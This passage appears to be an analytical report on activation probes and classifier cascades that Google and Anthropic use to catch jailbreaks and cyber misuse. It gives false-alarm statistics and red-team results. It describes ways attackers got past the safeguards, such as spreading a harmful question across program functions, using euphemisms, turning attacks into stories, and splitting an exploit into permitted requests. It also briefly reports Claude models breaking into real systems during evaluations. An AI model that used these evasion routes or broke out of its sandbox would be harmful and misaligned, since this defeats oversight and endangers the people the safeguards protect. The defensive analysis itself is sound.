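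Combining the two should still bring some benefit, because they make different mistakes. On a set of known jailbreaks, the selected probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. A cascade can catch only the missed stories that score above the lower threshold, and an attacker who can test prompts against the system can look for ones that score below that threshold. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

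### Anthropic's cascades

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built their cascades to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier system checked the user's input and the model's output with separate classifiers. Attackers got around it by scattering a harmful question across the functions of a program, or by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input. It was harder to evade but used 50% more compute.

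A two-stage version of the exchange classifier reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. Newer models and more efficient software produced a threefold saving, so the two-stage design itself contributed a factor of only about 1.8. The first stage is a language model that uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If checking an exchange with the second stage takes 1 unit of compute, the average per exchange is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which is why replacing it with a probe saves so much.

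In the final system, a linear probe reads activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model replies. Unlike the Gemini probe, it never blocks anything by itself. When its score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

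If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, because the classifier's low score outweighs the probe's mildly positive one. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier rank attacks less similarly than two text classifiers do. In tests on saved jailbreaks with an earlier Claude model, a probe alone performed nearly as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more benign scientific requests. Such mistakes are acceptable in a first stage because they only lead to extra computation.

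| System | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe-based system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and eight times less than the two-stage one. The researchers ran it on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of exchanges. The researchers compare this with 0.38% in an earlier Anthropic study, but in their own measurements the two preceding systems refused slightly less than 0.05%. Those measurements cover different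 periods, so the difference may not mean much.

Red-teamers, people paid to find ways around the safeguards, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-based system. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as a method that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Finding it took 30 hours. They found no method that worked on all eight questions.

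This is the lowest rate of discovery in the table, but one vulnerability is too few to show that the system is more robust than its predecessor. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about half the time. Experts outside the bounty programme found methods that worked on all the questions against the two-stage system, using considerable effort and automated tools. There is much stronger evidence that the probe saved computation without an obvious loss of protection. The tests concern detailed answers to weapons questions, so they provide little evidence about an agent that carries out an attack through many tool calls.

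### False alarms per step, session and account

A false positive rate is meaningful only if the developer specifies the unit it applies to. The system could raise an alarm on a token and stop the reply, on a step and block a tool call, on a session and call a reviewer, or on an account and suspend the user. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. False alarms add up over steps, as they do over the windows of a long input, so a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent steps gives a 40% chance of at least one in the session. If the false alarms always occur together, the chance stays at 5%, so the rate per step does not determine the rate per session.

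Accounts have the same problem on a larger scale. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per session, an innocent customer who runs 200 independent sessions has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Repetition also helps to catch attackers. If the monitor detects only 20% of an attacker's sessions, ten independent sessions give it an 89% chance of at least one true alarm. If the developer acts only after two alarms, the chance of acting against the customer falls below 2%, and against the attacker to 62%. Real errors are not independent, and a legitimate penetration tester may trigger alarms every day, so a developer would have to measure these rates on whole accounts.

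In Gao's main test, a small open model repeatedly attempted tasks from the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo. After the model read the planted instruction, a monitor predicted whether the model would obey it. A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. Gao also grouped every ten attempts at the same task into one case, to represent a system that retries. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

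Thresholds can also fail on new tasks. Gao set thresholds to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, but a last-token probe raised false alarms in 18.7% of the test cases, and a monitor that also used the text did so in 20.0%. If the new tasks had resembled the calibration tasks, the probe's result would have had a probability of about 0.2%. A monitor that used only text also reached 20.0%, so the problem is not specific to activations.

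The choice of unit also determines how much benign data a developer needs. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent benign sessions. The chance that the true false positive rate still exceeds α is at most $(1-α)^m$. To keep this chance below δ, the developer needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a probe's false positive rate is at most 5% requires 59 independent benign sessions with no false alarms. Showing that it is at most 0.1% requires 2,995. Three thousand steps from 30 sessions don't meet the second requirement, because steps from the same session are not independent. In a second test, on web-browsing tasks, Gao had only 23 independent benign units. This was too few to certify even a 10% rate, so Gao set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

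A strict limit on false alarms can also prevent a monitor from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes monitors that read agents' records to warn of failed tasks rather than misuse. With a target of at most 10% false alarms, 25 of 48 monitor runs raised no alert on any test trajectory. Successful trajectories had reached the highest risk level so often that any threshold that flagged this level would have exceeded the target.

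Long sessions also reduce the computation a cascade saves. If a probe had an independent 5.5% chance of escalating each step, 94% of 50-step sessions would reach the second stage at least once. A second stage that rereads the whole record each time has more to read at every later escalation, unless it can reuse its earlier computation. Language-model monitors also miss harmful actions more often in very long transcripts, so escalation does not remove the difficulty of monitoring long sessions.

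### The value of the original model's activations

Since a second model can read the transcript, a developer may ask what the monitored model's own activations add. They can't contain information that is absent from the model's full input, because the model computes them from that input. Gao makes this point formally: if $O$ is everything visible to the model, $A$ its activations and $Y$ the outcome to predict, then

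$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

where $I$ is the information that $A$ adds about $Y$ once $O$ is known. Activations can still help in practice, because a simple probe may find in them what a text classifier would need far more data or computation to work out.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the exact activations from the original run matter. In the main task, four open models judged whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a small set of trainable weights added to the same model and switched on only after the answer, so it could read the stored computation without changing it.

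The researchers trained other monitors on altered replays of the same interactions. One replay paraphrased the post, another kept every word but put the whole conversation inside a single user message, and a third kept the text and format but added a system prompt. All the monitors had to predict what the model had done in the original run.

The monitors with the original computation had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The two kinds of replay that kept the exact words reached 0.95 to 0.97, and the paraphrases reached 0.87 to 0.91. The original computation was better than the best replay on every model, but by at most 0.014. It helped more on posts where paraphrasing changed the answer the model gave without the hint.

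In a second task, which resembled agent work, two of the models retrieved a proposed code change containing a planted instruction to accept it, and the monitor predicted whether the model would have rejected the change without that instruction. The original computation again scored only about 0.01 higher than the best replay. But putting the conversation into a single message lowered the score by 0.036 on one model and 0.053 on the other, so a replay of an agent's run should probably keep the original message and tool format.

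Neither task involves a user who is trying to do harm. Every replay also ran through the monitored model itself, so the experiment doesn't show that a different, smaller model would do as well. Gao's comparisons with text monitors had mixed results. On the high-stakes inputs from McKenzie and colleagues, adding a probe to a word-based classifier raised the catch rate from 38% to 64%, with the threshold set for at most 5% false alarms. On AgentDojo, where the text monitor also used forecasts from a larger language model, adding the probe didn't improve results.

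For a developer who already runs the model, the fact that saving its activations takes little extra computation is a stronger reason to use them than any unique information they contain. In Gao's timing test, saving one layer's activations added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight. Replaying the session instead requires processing the whole transcript again.

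## Which developers run probes on live traffic

Google and Anthropic have published accounts of running activation probes on live traffic to detect cyberattacks. To handle long inputs, Google DeepMind's researchers changed how the probe combines its token scores but still trained mostly on short prompts, while Anthropic gave long agent tasks extra weight in the training data.

What a developer calls a "classifier" may be a probe or a language model that reads the text. The classifiers that guarded against weapons misuse on Claude Opus 4 were language models, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, describe a probe as part of the newer safeguards against cyberattacks.

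### Cyberattack probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of cyber misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. This confirms live use, but not how closely the deployed probe resembles the one they selected. The error rates they report come from test sets, not the deployed system.

They chose cyberattacks partly because harmful requests in this domain are hard to distinguish from harmless ones. They look very similar to valuable defensive requests and somewhat similar to ordinary programming requests, which are even more common.

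The researchers acknowledge that their methods only partly address jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, and do little to stop attackers who adapt. They cite work arguing that preventing such adaptive attacks may be impossible. When a score passes the threshold, the system can run what they call a "misuse mitigation" instead of continuing the reply.

The study's restriction to input matters more for agents than for chat. An agent's tool calls become part of the model's next input, so an input probe can read a harmful call only after the software has carried it out. This may be early enough to stop a long break-in, but not a single command that deletes a database.

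### Monitoring without blocking on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to vetted partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the model's system card, Anthropic says probes monitor three categories of use, which are defined by the activity rather than the user's intentions. "Prohibited use" covers activities that are very rarely benign, such as developing computer worms. "High risk dual use" covers activities that have some benign purposes but could cause significant harm, such as writing exploits. "Dual use" covers activities that are often benign, such as searching for vulnerabilities.

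Anthropic did not block anything when these probes raised an alarm, because the partners were trusted defenders who needed the model for security work. It planned to block prohibited uses and many or most high-risk dual uses on models for general release.

### From monitoring to blocking on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of them and is available only to vetted partners. The *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a cascade modelled on Anthropic's earlier weapons classifiers, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a trained language model.

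On most interfaces, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers in place of Fable 5. A false alarm therefore usually gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than ending the session.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated red-teamers. The company weighted the data towards longer agent tasks because these make widespread abuse possible. Success with this system is therefore not evidence that a probe trained on short prompts would work on agents.

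Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes the same two stages with a small change in wording. The June probe escalates traffic it flags as suspicious, and the September probe escalates traffic it flags as "cyber related". If Anthropic means this literally, the probe detects a topic and the language model judges whether the traffic is harmful. Detecting a topic is much easier than judging harm, and even a probe with a crude training contrast might do it well. But the new wording may just be a looser description of the same probe.

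Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the classifiers on its generally released models run on both inputs and outputs in real time.

| System | Domain | What the safeguards read | What follows a flag | Published figures that bear on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Cyberattacks | Input, in the published study | A "misuse mitigation" | Test results on long and multi-turn inputs |
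| Claude Mythos Preview | Three categories of cyber use | Exchanges with vetted partners | Monitoring, no block | None in the description of the probes |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cyberattacks and dual-use security work | Input and output | Language-model classifier, then usually a weaker model | Share of exploit runs flagged by the whole system |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The same, but allows searches for flaws in source code | Input and output | The same | Block rates of the whole system on harmful and defensive work |

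### Four categories of cyber use

After Fable 5 returned from a US export ban in July, Anthropic published a more detailed account of what its cyber classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, exfiltration of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving from one machine to another inside a network | Block |
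| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Mostly allow, although the classifiers still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow |

Anthropic says legitimate and harmful cases of high-risk dual use differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Fable 5 blocks both because the company does not yet have good enough controls to limit access to people it trusts. This is sensible, because probes also have trouble telling authorized actions from forbidden ones.

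Anthropic handles authorization mostly by checking who the customer is. Its Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals fewer interruptions, and in October 2026 Anthropic expanded it to three levels of access. An approved penetration tester can do work that the safeguards would block for an unknown user, even if the two sessions look identical.

The low-risk category largely overlaps with what Anthropic calls a safety margin, where the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Some of the false alarms therefore result from where Anthropic chose to set the threshold, not from the classifier's failure to learn to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones.

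The cyber classifiers do not cover fraud or scams without malware or another cyber element. Separate classifiers block some of the activities that the cyber classifiers leave out. A strong record against cyberattacks would therefore be weak evidence of how well classifiers detect an agent that uses email and payment tools to defraud people.

### Tests on long agent tasks

ExploitBench provides the most direct evidence on long runs. In each run, the agent gets a vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

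The second stage receives only what the probe escalates, so the probe must have flagged at least those 407 runs, or 99% of the total. That is impressive for a test of this length, but every run was an attempt to write an exploit, so a probe that escalated all security work would have scored just as well.

The timing of the alarms is harder to interpret. The agent's task was always to build an exploit, but the average alarm came at turn 27. The safeguards may respond more strongly to the agent's exploit code than to a description of the task, or a few very late alarms may have raised the average. Anthropic does not report how far the agent had got when the alarm came. In a separate internal test that made no attempt to evade the safeguards, blocking kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of attack tasks, according to The Hacker News (2026), so the alarms evidently came early enough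 at least on those tasks.

Adaptive attackers are a harder test. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could send Fable 5 up to 400 turns, split a task into smaller pieces and return to an earlier point after being blocked. It completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. A drop this large is good evidence that the new safeguards make attacks harder, although the models themselves also differ.

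The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak more quickly, getting answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious tool calls in a row, but they could not reliably complete long tasks. These results were interim, and the institute had to adapt its methods to long agent sessions during a short testing period.

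A public bounty had produced two successful jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts by early June, both on simpler tasks. The contestants attacked a version of Opus 4.8 protected by the same language-model classifier and a probe trained on the same data but on Opus 4.8's activations. Unlike Anthropic's own attacker, they could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or go back after a block. These limits may partly explain the low success rate.

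One outside company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware. It reported that the classifiers detected not only risky keywords but also the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces appeared together, as a monitor of long sessions must. This does not show that the probe combines evidence across steps, because the second stage, which reads the text, could have detected the pattern.

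### Attacks split into permitted requests

The September tests included the kind of attack that has caused the most trouble for monitors throughout the research. According to Anthropic, the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, but did not get a working exploit from that model alone.

In ten sessions, however, the testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as a fix and a test to verify it. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall objective. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. Four of the sessions led to a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical final steps. In one of the four, the testers spread the pieces across new conversations.

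Anthropic points out that its policy allows each of these requests, and expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. That is a reasonable defence of the classifier, which worked as intended, but it is less reassuring about the approach as a whole, because no probe could have found the missing objective in Fable 5.1's activations. The same method would become more dangerous if a future model could supply pieces that weaker models cannot.

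Reviewing stored conversations may catch some of these attacks. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect abuse spread over several requests, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains. Such a review would not help if the attacker used another company's model for the incriminating steps.

### False alarms in everyday use

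At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said the weaker model took over in under 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News notes, this figure includes correct blocks, so it is not a false positive rate. It also covers all the safeguards combined.

The average rate at which sessions trigger the safeguards can be much lower than the rate for agent sessions alone. Suppose 80% of sessions are short chats and 20% are long agent sessions. If 1% of the chats and 21% of the agent sessions trigger the safeguards, the overall rate is 5%. The real split may be very different, but the published figure is consistent with this one.

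The safeguards appear to interrupt ordinary agent work. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it said that a new classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The software blogger paddo (2026) later pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, although the two models have identical weights. Anthropic attributed the difference to cyber safeguards, and paddo says the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

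The gap gives a rough lower limit on the false alarm rate in that test. Even if the weaker model failed every task it took over, the safeguards would have had to intervene in about 5% of attempts to lower the score by 5.1 points. The weaker model probably solved some of those tasks, so the true share is likely higher. This assumes that none of the gap is due to chance.

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 on real security-related traffic from two earlier models, using only sessions that a language model had classified as purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it accepted the extra false alarms because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks.

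By November the safeguards were blocking users less often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If the total counts only these two kinds, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

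A fall in blocks could mean fewer false alarms, a more permissive policy or more missed attacks. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would rule out more missed attacks, but the block counts alone cannot confirm this.

### Why outsiders cannot work out the probe's error rates

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 and 5.1 describe the probe and the language model together. Two probes could each escalate 407 of 410 exploit runs, while one escalates 5% of benign agent sessions and the other 60%. If the language model clears nearly all of the benign sessions, customers see almost the same number of blocks with either probe. Only the developer can tell that the first probe is far better at distinguishing misuse from benign use.

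The way a developer collects test data can also hide misses. To evaluate how Fable 5.1 handles searches for vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic from what it calls its "monitoring linear probes" and had a language model grade it. If the sample contained only sessions those probes had flagged, it could not reveal the sessions they missed. On another test of harmful cyber requests, the system reached the evaluation's ceiling, so the result does not show how it fails on harder cases.

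Publicly known incidents do not show how well deployed probes work. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic says the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, so the cases are not failures of a deployed probe. Anthropic has since added a classifier to its own evaluations that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It does not say whether this classifier is a probe.

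Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. An attacker who knew the threshold, or had examples of missed attacks, would know what to imitate. Even knowing that a request was blocked helps an attacker, which is why Anthropic lists the inability to go back after a block as a limitation of its bounty. Live sessions also contain customers' code and data, and Anthropic says it graded its traffic samples with a privacy-preserving method. But a developer could publish the shares of harmful and benign agent sessions that its probe escalates without revealing the threshold or anyone's conversation.
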